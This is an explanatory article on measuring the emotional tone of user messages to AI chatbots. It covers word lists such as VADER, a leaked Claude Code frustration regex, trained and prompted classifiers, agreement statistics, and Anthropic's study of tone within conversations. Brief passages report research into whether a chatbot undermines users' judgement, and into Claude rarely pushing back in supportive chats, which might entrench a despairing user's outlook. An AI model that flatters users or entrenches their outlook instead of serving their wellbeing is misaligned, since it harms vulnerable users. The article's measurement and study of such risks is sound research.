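# Emotional tone analysis of user messages in AI chat: methods and reliability

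## What emotional tone analysis measures

Emotional tone analysis of user messages uses software to label how positive, negative or emotional people sound when they write to an AI chatbot. It grew out of sentiment analysis, which took shape around 2000 with programs that sorted customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Companies and academic researchers now use it on conversation logs too large for anyone to read. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) tracked how users' tone shifts while they discuss personal problems with Claude, the company's chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) searched more than three million conversations with OpenAI's chatbot for signs of emotional engagement.

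In an invented chat, a user who has had a bad morning at work sends a chatbot six messages and gets a reply to each. The first reads "my boss tore my report apart in front of everyone, I feel sick". In the second, the user pastes in the boss's email, which calls the report "sloppy and disappointing", and types "rewrite the summary" underneath. The next three are "no, shorter", "ok" and "add the Q3 numbers". The last, sent half an hour after the first, is "perfect, thanks!!"

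*Expressed tone* is the emotion that a user's words convey. For example, a user may sound unhappy at the start of a conversation, neutral for most of the middle, and pleased at the end. Anyone with the transcript can argue for or against a reading of the tone by pointing to the words.

*Felt emotion* is what the user experiences while writing, and the transcript is weak evidence of it. A user who writes "Perfect, thanks!!" may be relieved, or may still feel sick, thank everybody out of habit and want to close the window. To find out, a researcher usually has to ask the user, but these *self-reports* can also be wrong because people misjudge and misremember their moods.

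The AI's *effect* on a user is the difference between how the user ended up and how they would have ended up without the chatbot, or with a different one. The rewritten summary may have helped, but half an hour went by, and the boss may have apologised between "ok" and the Q3 numbers. The six messages aren't enough to tell what the AI changed.

These questions require different methods, and Phang and colleagues used one for each. They used classifiers (programs that assign labels from a fixed set) to look for emotional signs in the conversations, and questionnaires to ask people about loneliness and dependence. To measure effects, they randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different tasks for 28 days. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial could compare one version with another but not with using no chatbot.

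In *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, Mohammad (2021) separates the emotion a writer tries to convey, the emotion a reader perceives, and the emotionality of the language regardless of whose emotion it is. He warns that many systems capture only the last of these while their makers state some other goal. For example, if a user quotes an email from their boss containing the phrase "sloppy and disappointing," the user's message contains emotional language that does not express the user's emotion.

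### Sentiment, emotion labels and affective cues

*Sentiment*, or *valence*, is how positive or negative a text sounds on a single scale. *Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2020) lists the usual forms: a choice of positive, negative or neutral, a star rating, or a number between 0 and 1. "Sentiment" also has a second meaning, which can make studies hard to compare. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about chatbots, it means the author's stance toward the AI system in the post. By that definition, the user's opening message has no sentiment because it is about a boss rather than the AI system.

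Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) shows that the company instructed its model to rate text on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive", considering only outwardly expressed feeling and ignoring the subject matter. A statement of feeling peaceful at the thought of death therefore counts as positive, and text with no clear sign of feeling must be rated "neutral". Other designers could reasonably choose differently. Mohammad gives the example of a speaker who says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is terrible, but the speaker may be a newsreader, so the system's designers have to decide in advance whether such a sentence is negative or neutral.

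An *emotion label* is a named category such as anger, joy or gratitude. Labels can separate anger from sadness, which a single scale would merge as negative even though they call for quite different replies. The result depends heavily on which labels are on the list. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, labelled customer service chats with ten named emotions, a neutral label and a fallback for anything else. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, used 27 emotions plus neutral. The user probably felt embarrassed in front of everyone, and only the longer list includes embarrassment.

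An *affective cue* is a specific sign that emotion is shaping a conversation, such as seeking support or using affectionate language. Cues need not be positive or negative. A user who calls the chatbot a best friend sounds cheerful, but a researcher worried about dependence would still want to count the message.

### From single messages to users over time

Software can score the emotional tone of a single message, the user's side of a conversation, the whole conversation, or one user's messages over weeks or months, and the result can depend on which of these it scores.

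Anthropic converted its five labels to numbers from −1 to +1. On that scale, the six invented messages might score −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 0 and +0.5 if the classifier mistakes the boss's adjectives for the user's own. The mean is then slightly negative (−0.08), the median is neutral, the minimum is negative and the maximum is positive. *Sentiment Matters* (2025), a study of people talking to autonomous vehicles, tried all four of these, as well as the mode, as summaries of a conversation.

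Anthropic instead compared the first three user messages with the last three, in conversations with at least six. This is a simple *tone trajectory*, a measure of change from start to end. The invented scores average −0.33 in the first half and +0.17 in the second, a rise of 0.5. If the classifier ignores the boss's pasted email, the second message scores 0 and the rise shrinks to 0.33, so the email accounts for a third of the apparent improvement.

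A score for a whole conversation includes the chatbot's words, which are often warmer than the user's. Phang and colleagues dealt with this by building five classifiers for the whole conversation, twelve for user messages, six for the assistant's messages and two for a user message together with the reply. In part of their work, they counted a cue as present in a conversation if it appeared in any single message, which, as they note, makes false alarms more likely in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 5% of five-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Heavy users, who are often the people of most interest, may have many long conversations.

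At the level of the user over time, Phang and colleagues calculated the share of each person's conversations that contained a given cue. Anthropic did no analysis at this level. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use develops, argues that the user's path across conversations is a critical unit of analysis. The case seems strong for emotional questions, because a person could sound a little better by the end of every conversation and still sound worse each week if each conversation starts lower than the last.

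### How chat differs from reviews and posts

Most classifiers are trained on product reviews and social media posts, which people write largely to express a view, whereas they write to chatbots mostly to get something done. In a review, emotional language nearly always concerns the product. Posts are messier, but their emoticons, hashtags and stretched spellings (such as Mohammad's example "happeee") often express feeling openly.

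In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) classified 2,000 English messages to ChatGPT, half from 2023 and half from 2025. About 98% were directives, meaning requests to do a task or provide information. Mainly social messages, such as greetings and thanks, fell from 2.3% in 2023 to 1.6% in 2025, and the share of directives with politeness markers fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. All the messages came from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly, so private chats may well contain more emotion. Still, a classifier will detect little emotion in most ordinary chatbot messages.

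Blunt wording is a poor guide to a user's mood in AI chat. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared customers' messages to human service agents with messages to chatbots. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar, while the strength of expressed emotion differed by less than 1%, which was not statistically significant. A language model produced all of these scores, so the finding about emotion itself depends on tone analysis. Still, the results suggest that people normally address machines with messages like "no, shorter", which a classifier trained to detect rudeness in human correspondence could easily mislabel as irritated.

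User messages also contain text that the user did not write. Šekrst and Karlić found that raw text submitted with no instruction roughly doubled, from about 4% of directives to about 8%. Many other messages combine pasted and typed text, as the user's second message does, usually with nothing to mark the boundary. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested how well 20 language models find that boundary. Each model was given 300 passages to edit, with a casual comment from the user on the line below. The comment ended up inside the edited passage in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases, depending on the model. Explicit markers around the passage helped 19 of the 20 models, but a blank line before the comment did not significantly help any. These are error rates for editing, not tone, but they show that models often confuse the user's words with pasted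 text. The problem is hard to correct afterwards. WildChat, a large public collection of real chatbot conversations, for example, has no labels for pasted text. Code causes a similar problem because error messages are full of words like "fatal", "failed" and "killed".

The emotional tone of a short reply often depends on the messages before it. Of the 2025 messages, 58.3% continued an earlier exchange, with instructions such as "Continue" or "Try again". "Try again" may express encouragement or exasperation, and "ok" may express agreement or resignation. A classifier that processes each message alone cannot distinguish between these meanings. One that also processes the previous turn is more likely to succeed, but it may attribute the chatbot's tone to the user.

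### Accuracy and agreement

*Accuracy* is the share of a classifier's labels that match a set of reference labels, usually supplied by people. It overstates how well a classifier works when one label is much more common than the others. In the conversations examined in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), the human users' language was 95% neutral, 5% polite and 0.1% impolite. A classifier that always answered "neutral" would be 95% accurate at judging politeness but would never find an impolite message.

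*Precision* and *recall* look at one label at a time. For the label "angry", precision is the share of messages the classifier calls angry that really are angry according to the reference labels. Recall is the share of the angry messages that the classifier finds. The *F1 score* is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low, so a classifier cannot score well by labeling every message angry. When there are many labels, researchers often average the F1 scores across them (the "macro" average), which gives a rare emotion the same weight as a common one.

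An *agreement coefficient* measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two people sort 100 messages into "neutral" and "emotional". They agree on 80, and each of them calls 80 messages neutral. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, both would say "neutral" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would say "emotional" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.68. Cohen's kappa, the commonest coefficient, is the agreement achieved above chance divided by the most that was possible:

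kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

On this scale 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 80 agreements must consist of 70 neutral messages and 10 emotional ones, which means that each labeller confirmed only half of the other's 20 emotional messages. With the first labeller's answers as the reference, the second can be set beside a program that always answers "neutral":

| Measure | Second labeller | Always "neutral" |
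|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision for "emotional" | 0.50 | undefined |
| Recall for "emotional" | 0.50 | 0 |
| F1 for "emotional" | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.375 | 0 |

A low kappa on mostly neutral chat partly reflects the rarity of emotion. If each labeller had called half the messages neutral, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar coefficient that also works with more than two labellers and with ordered scales, where it counts "negative" versus "very negative" as a smaller disagreement than "negative" versus "positive".

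Published studies still often report raw percentage agreement. Anthropic reported that Claude and human labellers agreed 89.8% of the time on whether the chatbot had pushed back against a user, but gave no figure corrected for chance agreement. Pushback occurred in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations in the main study. If the 100 conversations in the check were similar, a program that always answered "no" would have done about as well.

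All of these measures also depend on who labeled the reference data. Most reference labels are *third-party labels*, which come from readers, so a high score means that the classifier's interpretation of a text closely matches that of other readers. Li and colleagues instead asked the writers of social media posts to label their own emotions. A score against those labels comes closer to measuring felt emotion, but neither kind of score measures the AI's effect on the user.

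Some researchers think changes in users' tone, averaged over enough conversations, are useful evidence of how chatbots affect people. Others argue that tone does not show what users feel or what the AI caused, no matter how many conversations are averaged.

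## How a classifier assigns a tone to a message

Software can assign a tone by looking up words in a list, applying associations learned from labelled examples, or asking a general language model in ordinary English. Three more invented messages show how the results differ. "This summary is horrible" is a plain complaint. "Great, thanks" is a sarcastic reply to a chatbot that has just deleted a table the user asked it to keep. "Give me a synonym for terrible" is a neutral request from someone polishing a letter.

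### Word lists and VADER

*VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) introduced a word list for social media posts, and researchers still apply the list to chatbot messages. Hutto and Gilbert collected more than 9,000 candidate entries, including emoticons, slang and acronyms such as "LOL", and paid ten people to rate each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They dropped entries whose average rating was zero or whose ratings varied too much, which left about 7,500. "Great" has a weight of 3.1, "good" 1.9, "okay" 0.9 and "horrible" −2.5.

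VADER finds the words in a message that are on its list, adjusts their weights and adds up the weights. The adjustments come from a close reading of 800 tweets. Hutto and Gilbert also asked 30 people to rate altered versions of the same tweets, to measure the size of the effect of punctuation, capitals and intensifiers.

- An exclamation mark strengthens the score by about 0.29.
- Capitals strengthen a word by about 0.73 if other words in the message are in lower case.
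- An intensifier such as "extremely" strengthens a word by about 0.29, while "marginally" weakens it.
- A negation among the three words before a listed word reverses its sign. Looking back three words catches nearly 90% of negations.
- "But" halves the weights before it and raises the weights after it by half.

Under the rule for "but", the message "great, but the table is horrible" scores (3.1 × 0.5) + (−2.5 × 1.5) = −2.2. The program then converts the sum, s, to a score between −1 and +1:

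score = s / √(s² + 15)

Scores above +0.05 count as positive, scores below −0.05 count as negative, and anything between them is neutral.

The complaint scores −0.54, which fits its tone. "Great" on its own would score 0.62 and "thanks" raises the total, so VADER rates the sarcastic message as clearly positive. If "terrible" has about the same weight as "horrible", the synonym request scores about the same as the complaint. VADER has no rule for sarcasm and no way to distinguish a word the user applies to something from a word the user only mentions.

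Researchers can also change the cut-offs. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) compared the VADER scores of users' messages with those of a chatbot's replies, and treated scores within 0.1 of zero as neutral. This changes the label only for scores close to zero. "Okay" on its own scores 0.23, so it counts as positive under either cut-off, even when the user is giving up.

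### The frustration pattern in Claude Code

In 2026, Anthropic's commercial programming assistant, Claude Code, was using a much cruder list than VADER. On 31 March, Anthropic accidentally released about 512,000 lines of the product's source code by shipping a file containing the readable source with the installation package (Kim, 2026, *The Claude Code Source Leak*). Developers soon found a component that checks users' prompts for signs of frustration. Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* identifies it as "userPromptKeywords.ts".

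The check is a regular expression (regex), a search pattern that a computer compares with the text character by character. Docs.rs' *ai-agent 0.88.0*, a third-party program modelled on the leaked code, contains a version of the pattern that fits the fragments quoted in the press. This version ignores capitalization and matches only whole words. Some words and phrases trigger a match on their own, such as "wtf", "ffs", "horrible", "awful", "so frustrating" and "this sucks". "Broken", "useless" and "terrible" trigger one only when an expletive comes directly before them.

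Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* quotes the developer Rahat Chowdhury, who found that a match sends the entry "is_negative: true" to the company's analytics and does not change the chatbot's behaviour. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied that Anthropic plots the signal on a dashboard and uses it to help judge whether people are having a good experience. The entry records only a yes or a no, not how annoyed the user was or why.

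Interviewed for Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, Kim found it ironic that a language model company would use a regex for sentiment analysis, but called the choice pragmatic. A regex costs practically nothing to run, while sending every prompt to a language model would be expensive at Claude Code's scale. In Kim's view, the signal only has to show whether frustration rises or falls from one release to the next. This explanation is plausible, but Kim is an outsider and Anthropic did not respond to the magazine.

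The pattern flags the complaint, does not flag the synonym request, and misses the sarcasm. This is better than VADER's result, but largely by luck. If the two adjectives were swapped, the pattern would miss "this summary is terrible" and flag "give me a synonym for horrible" as negative.

The pattern misses most frustrated users who don't swear. It does not match "You've ignored my instructions three times now", "no, shorter", a misspelled "horible" or a curse in Spanish. It also flags delighted users who do swear, because "holy shit, it works" contains a listed word. These errors matter less for a chart that compares releases, as long as the same share of annoyed users swears each month. If Claude Code became popular in a profession where people swear less, the line on the chart could fall without anyone being happier.

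### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier uses associations learned from examples instead of a hand-made list. For emotion labels, many researchers take the examples from *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a set of 58,009 English Reddit comments labeled by people. Three raters marked each comment with any of 27 emotions or "neutral", and two more raters labeled it if no two of the first three agreed on a label. The raters didn't see the comment's author or forum. They had to choose "neutral" whenever they weren't certain of any emotion, so the label covers unclear comments as well as calm ones.

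These comments differ from chat messages in ways that affect the classifier. Each is 3 to 30 tokens long, counting words and punctuation marks, so "great, thanks" barely qualifies and "ok" is too short. Demszky and colleagues also excluded forums where more than 30% of comments were neutral, to balance the sentiments. A classifier trained on this mixture may well report too much emotion in chat, where most messages are plain requests.

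The classifier itself is usually an *encoder* such as BERT or RoBERTa, a language model that turns text into numbers instead of writing replies. The program splits the message into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. The encoder then adjusts each token's numbers in the light of the other tokens, layer by layer, so that "terrible" ends up with different numbers in "a synonym for terrible" and "a terrible summary". A final layer produces one raw score, z, for each label, and a standard formula turns it into a probability:

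p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw score of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.90, and −3.5 gives 0.03. During training, the software compares these probabilities with the raters' labels and slightly adjusts the model's millions of weights to reduce the difference. Each of the 28 labels has its own probability, so the probabilities need not add up to 1, and one message can count as both grateful and amused.

Someone then has to choose a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, *roberta-base-go_emotions*, a RoBERTa model trained on this dataset, finds only about 40% of the labels that the raters gave, according to its Hugging Face page. A lower threshold would find more of them but also raise more false alarms. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a study of people's relationships with chatbots, used a similar classifier and discarded only values below 0.05. If the sarcastic "great, thanks" gets 0.95 for gratitude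 and 0.06 for annoyance, a threshold of 0.5 keeps only gratitude, while a threshold of 0.05 also keeps annoyance, probably along with low scores for several emotions that nobody expressed.

The complaint will most likely get a negative label such as disapproval or annoyance. The synonym request has a fair chance of being labeled "neutral" because the encoder takes the surrounding words into account. The sarcastic thanks will almost certainly be labeled gratitude. More training on isolated comments wouldn't help much with this, since a human rater who saw only those two words would probably choose gratitude too. *Emo Pillars* (2025) cites an analysis of the GoEmotions comments which found that more labels fit a comment when its context is missing.

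Longer messages need one more step. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran the RoBERTa model on each sentence separately and combined the results, giving longer sentences more weight:

p(e | x) = Σ (|s| / L) × p(e | s)

Here e is an emotion, x is the message, s is each of its sentences in turn, |s| is the length of s in characters, and L is the total length of all the sentences. Ko and Geiping studied debates between language models, in which turns are long and contain several emotional cues. They chose the formula to make the estimate more robust.

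Weighting each sentence's score by its length suits users' messages less well. For example, a user might write "I'm so disappointed." (20 characters) and follow it with a request of 180 characters. If the classifier gives disappointment a probability of 0.90 in the short sentence and 0.02 in the request, the weighted average is (0.1 × 0.90) + (0.9 × 0.02) = 0.108. A simple average of the two sentences would be 0.46, and the maximum would be 0.90. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would detect the disappointment only if it used the maximum, even though the user stated it outright.

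### Prompted classifiers

A prompted classifier needs no training examples of its own. A researcher writes an instruction, a general language model answers it, and a short program extracts the label from the answer. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instruction used. It describes the model as an emotion annotation assistant, lists the 28 GoEmotions labels and requires all that apply, or "neutral" if the text expresses no specific emotion. The model must return only a list of labels in JSON, a standard data format. The text to label comes last.

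How the instruction defines tone can determine the result. Inoshita and colleagues asked in one task which emotions a text expresses, and in another for ratings of how the text makes the reader feel. "My grandmother died on Sunday, draft a notice for the paper" contains no open statement of feeling, so the answer to the first question could reasonably be "neutral", but the answer to the second should be something unpleasant. The definition matters even for a plain complaint such as "this summary is horrible". If the instruction asks for the user's opinion of the chatbot's work, the complaint is clearly negative. If it asks only for clear signs of the user's own feelings, as Anthropic's does, "neutral" is defensible, because a person can call a summary horrible calmly.

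The researcher also decides how much of the conversation to supply. A language model will probably label "great, thanks" as gratitude if it is given only that message. A capable model should change the label to annoyance if it is also given the user's earlier request to keep the table and the reply that left it out. When earlier messages are included, the instruction has to state which message to label. Phang and colleagues told their model that the earlier messages were only context for classifying the final one.

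Inoshita and colleagues measured how heavily models rely on explicit words when they have no context. They gave four models 2,000 GoEmotions comments and compared the answers with the original raters' labels. The correlation was between 0.63 and 0.76 for gratitude, which people usually express with some form of "thank", but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval, which often has to be inferred from the situation. A model without context is likely to misread sarcastic thanks, because the wording is explicit but the meaning depends entirely on the situation.

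*Temperature* controls how random a model's answers are. At 0 the model always picks the most probable next token, and at higher settings it sometimes picks a less probable one. A temperature of 0 makes results easier to repeat, but *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) avoided it because identical answers may show only that one label is slightly more probable than the others. The study ran its models at 0.5 and 0.7 and looked for labels that recurred. For example, if a model returns "gratitude" seven times out of ten and "annoyance" three times, the researcher can see that the message is ambiguous, which would not be visible from a single answer.

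Extracting the label from a model's answer can go badly wrong. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, searched each answer for the permitted labels and recorded no label if they found none or more than one, so "negative at first, then positive" would get no label. A version of Llama 3.1 without chat training classified only 4% of film review sentences correctly when the prompts neither described the task nor listed the labels, mostly because it went on writing about the film instead of naming a sentiment. When the prompts included both the task description and the labels, it classified 73% correctly.

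If the labels are words on a scale, the researcher has to turn them into numbers. Ko and Geiping, who used a prompted classifier alongside the trained one, converted five levels of sentiment to a scale from −1 to +1, much as Anthropic did. Equal steps between levels are a convenient assumption, but they can affect the result. For example, a user's first two messages might be "very negative" and "neutral", and the last two both "negative". If "negative" is −0.5, both pairs add up to −1 and the measured tone has not changed. It would have improved if "negative" were −0.3 and got worse if it were −0.7.

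### Sensitivity to wording and to the model

Small changes to the wording of a prompt can alter the labels even when the definition stays the same. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) used a small version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, to sort transcribed speech into angry, happy, neutral and sad. Replacing the word "Predict" with "Select" in the instruction lowered accuracy from 44.5% to 41.1%, and listing the four emotions in a different order lowered it to 40.9%. The model was bad at the task even with the original wording. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) tested four prompts on two small Qwen models and also found that wording affected accuracy.

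Pecher and colleagues argue that much of this sensitivity comes from vague prompts. Drawing mainly on earlier studies, they assembled ten prompts that stated the task and the permitted labels and ten that did neither, and tested both sets on several Llama models. To avoid the extraction problem, they also compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each label word. By that measure, the Llama 3.1 model without chat training averaged 85.4% on film reviews with the clear prompts, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points across the ten wordings. With the vague prompts, it averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. The smaller Llama 3.2, however, did slightly worse on the same reviews with the clear prompts, and its results varied more.

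Chat-trained models, which most researchers would use, were steadier. With clear prompts, the chat-trained Llama 3.1 averaged 91.3% on the reviews, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Careful wording therefore seems to remove most of the prompt sensitivity when the choice is between positive and negative. It is less clear that this holds for classifying 28 emotions or detecting sarcasm. When sorting news stories into four topics, the same model averaged 68.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still lists prompt sensitivity among the main unresolved issues.

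The choice of model can affect the assigned tone more than the wording of the instruction. Inoshita and colleagues gave four models the same instruction and the same comments. GPT-5.4-mini used "neutral" 12 percentage points less often than the human raters did, and Llama 3.1 8B used it 14 points less often, while Qwen3-8B used it 16 points more often. Three of the four models also overreported disapproval by 16 to 27 points. The researchers deliberately included many comments on which the raters disagreed, so the gaps would probably be smaller on ordinary messages.

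A company that switched its classifier from GPT-5.4-mini to Qwen3-8B halfway through a year could see the share of messages labeled neutral rise by up to 28 percentage points with no change in its users. Successive versions of one model may differ less than these two, which come from different developers. But a provider can retire a version in the middle of a study, and the switch to its replacement would then look like a change in users' mood unless someone had run both versions on the same messages.

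### Cost, transparency, repeatability and context

| | Word list or pattern | Trained classifier | Prompted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing | Labelling and training once, then little | A fee or computing time for every answer |
| Transparency | Anyone can read the words and rules | The training data may be public, but the weights explain little | Anyone can read the instruction, but not how the model applies it |
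| Repeatability | Exact | Near exact, with a saved copy | Depends on temperature, wording and model version |
| Use of context | A few neighbouring words | Usually one message | As much of the conversation as the researcher supplies |

Prompted classifiers are no longer very expensive. Inoshita and colleagues put the cost of 640,000 answers at about $400, although half of the answers came from models on university computers. That is about 0.06 cents per answer, or 0.13 cents if the $400 covered only the other half. At those rates, asking one question about each message in three million conversations, with ten user messages each, would cost roughly $19,000 to $38,000, not counting any earlier messages included as context. Phang and colleagues kept costs down by asking broad questions first and skipping the detailed ones when the broad answers were all "no". A company that wants to check every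 prompt indefinitely still has good reason to prefer a regex.

A trained classifier can also match human judgement more closely than a much larger general model when the labels resemble its training data. Inoshita and colleagues measured how much each model's spread of labels differed from that of the human raters, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The trained RoBERTa model scored 0.30, and the four prompted models scored between 0.45 and 0.59. RoBERTa was trained on the same dataset, so the result does not show that it would do better on chatbot messages.

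Getting repeatable results takes more work with a prompted classifier than with VADER. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to record the prompts, settings, model version and time of each request, and to consider running a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, where nobody else can change it. VADER gives a message the same score every time without these steps, although the score can be wrong, as it is for "great, thanks".

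## The case for tone as evidence across many conversations

Researchers who treat tone as evidence compare thousands of conversations at a time. They argue that a classifier can misread individual messages, such as "great, thanks", and still show whether people tend to sound better or worse as they talk to a chatbot. They also point out that the other methods also have serious problems.

### Why researchers turn to conversation logs

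Phang and colleagues, who used both questionnaires and logs, note that survey answers may reflect users' self-perception more than their behaviour. Surveys also miss everyone who ignores them. The team showed an 11-question pop-up to selected ChatGPT users and received 4,076 responses in November 2024, about three months before OpenAI reported more than 400 million weekly users. In trials, people who must chat for five minutes a day, often on a set topic, may not behave as they would at home. Phang and colleagues expected this to dampen emotional use in their own trial.

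Logs record what people do when no researcher has asked them to do anything. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that most evidence about how people work with AI comes from surveys, laboratory studies and narrow tests, and that researchers need to analyse real conversations as well. Public collections of conversations are only a partial substitute for company logs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and found WildChat heavily skewed towards highly proficient "power" users. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) instead describes WildChat as skewed towards casual and creative use. Either skew would make WildChat a poor guide to what ordinary users sound like.

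Sample size matters most when the thing being studied is rare. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might be undermining users' own judgement, and found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At that rate, a sample of 500 conversations would probably contain none, while 1.5 million could contain more than a thousand.

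Automated labels also let researchers study private conversations without anyone reading them. Anthropic's tool (called Clio in 2025 and now Anthropic Insights) has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each conversation. Researchers receive only counts and short descriptions of groups of similar conversations, and the tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. OpenAI's system kept category labels and did not store the text for the study. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published outputs and failed.

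Because of this protection, nobody can open a conversation to find out why its label looks odd, and Anthropic admits that this makes errors hard to catch.

The statistical part of the argument is about those errors. Random mistakes partly cancel in an average, and the uncertainty of the average shrinks as the number of conversations grows:

standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the individual results and n is the number of conversations. Suppose the change in tone, measured on a scale from −1 to +1, has a standard deviation of 0.4, which includes the classifier's random mistakes. With 25 conversations the standard error is 0.08, so a true average rise of 0.05 would be indistinguishable from random variation. With 10,000 conversations the standard error is 0.004, and the same rise would be easy to detect.

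Some errors that never average out still cancel in a comparison. A classifier that scores every message 0.1 too low gets the start and the end of a conversation wrong by the same amount, and gets the change right. With yes-or-no cues, constant error rates shrink a difference between two groups but can't create one:

measured difference = (recall − false alarm rate) × true difference

The false alarm rate is the share of conversations without the cue that the classifier flags anyway. Suppose users seek emotional support in 10% of one group's conversations and 20% of another's. A classifier with a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5% will flag 10.5% and 16%. The measured gap is 5.5 percentage points, while the real gap is 10, so a gap measured this way is, if anything, an underestimate.

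Comparing tone across many conversations works only if the classifier makes the same mistakes at the same rate on both sides of the comparison. Suppose it mistakes pasted text for the user's own feelings, and people paste more at the start of a conversation than at the end. The measured change in tone will then be wrong, even with a million conversations. A larger sample reduces random error, but not errors that depend on when a message was written or who wrote it.

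### Anthropic's study of tone within conversations

Anthropic used logs to test whether Claude entrenches the outlook a person arrives with. This could happen because Claude rarely pushes back in supportive conversations. A despairing user might then sound worse with every reply. If this happened often, a large enough sample should show users' messages becoming more negative between the start and the end of a conversation.

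Anthropic randomly sampled 4,459,238 Claude.ai conversations from free and Pro accounts between 6 and 18 April 2025. It first removed conversations in which the user wanted a piece of content, such as a story, a cover letter or a work document. This step would probably remove the chat with the user whose boss tore up the report, even though the user felt sick, because the chat is mainly about rewriting a summary. Anthropic then used Claude to find conversations involving counselling, coaching, advice on relationships with other people, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay. It kept 131,484 such "affective" conversations, 2.9% of the sample.

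To check this sorting, three people labelled 100 conversations, and Claude agreed with them on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. Anthropic also had Claude judge separately whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant to the user. Of those that were, 86% fell into at least one of the affective categories. Many of the rest involved medical questions, dream interpretation or poetry, which Anthropic had deliberately left out of the categories. The categories therefore seem to cover most emotional use, although Claude made both judgements and could have missed the same conversations both times.

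The tone analysis covers a smaller set of conversations because Anthropic dropped roleplay, since there was too little of it, and kept only conversations with at least six user messages.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, assigned the tone. Its prompt lists joy, relief, freedom, peace, wonder and happiness as positive signs, and sadness, pain, suffering, crying, anger and frustration as negative ones. Anthropic ran it at a temperature of 0.2 so that a retry after a malformed answer could produce a different one. The tone prompt has a space only for the text to be scored, while the prompts for Anthropic's other labels begin with a transcript of the whole conversation, so the model apparently worked without Claude's replies. Omitting the replies keeps their warmth from affecting the user's score, but it also removes the context that would show that a "great, thanks" was sarcastic.

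The table shows how the calculation might go for an invented conversation of eight messages.

| User's message | Plausible label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "my sister hasn't spoken to me since her wedding and it hurts" | negative | −0.5 |
| "I cried so hard last night I couldn't breathe" | very negative | −1 |
| "she says I left early on purpose" | neutral | 0 |
| "I had a migraine" | not scored | |
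| "should I call or write?" | not scored | |
| "ok, write. keep it short" | neutral | 0 |
| "less formal" | neutral | 0 |
| "oh that's lovely, what a relief" | positive | +0.5 |

The first three scores average −0.5 and the last three average +0.17, so the measured rise is 0.67. Without the user's final message, the last three scores would all have been 0, and the rise would still have been 0.5. Three quarters of the measured rise therefore comes from the user turning from the distress to the letter. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that people may present a problem in negative terms and then discuss it more neutrally.

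Anthropic's description also fits a slightly different procedure, in which the model gives one label to the first three messages together and one to the last three. The same conversation might then go from "negative" to "positive", a rise of 1. Every change would be a multiple of 0.5, and many more conversations would show no change.

With either procedure, the comparison ignores the middle of the conversation. In a chat with 50 user messages, it leaves out 44, so a user could sound desperate halfway through and recover without affecting the result. It also excludes anyone who gave up after three or four messages. A user has usually received two replies from Claude before writing a third message, so the baseline already includes any effect of those replies.

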